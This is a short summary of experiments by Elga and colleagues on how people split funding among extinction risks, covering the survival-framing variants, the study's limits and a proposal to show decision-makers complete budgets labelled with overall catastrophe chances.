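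Elga and colleagues suspected that the wording might have caused the poor answers. In the second experiment, they told 797 people the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster. For another 492, they also calculated how many times larger full funding would make each chance of survival. Neither change improved the answers.

The experiments give good reason to distrust quick judgements about how to divide money among extinction risks. They don't suggest that people are naturally too cautious, because participants also paid too little attention to the greatest dangers. Those dangers deserved more money only because the chances of surviving each risk are multiplied together, so the results don't support giving bad cases extra weight.

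The experiments don't show whether ambiguity aversion is reasonable, since participants knew every probability and each problem had a correct answer. They also don't test intuitions about principles, such as whether a rational person could refuse free information. The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want to repeat the work with policymakers. In the meantime, they suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with the overall chance of catastrophe, so they don't have to multiply the separate risks by instinct.
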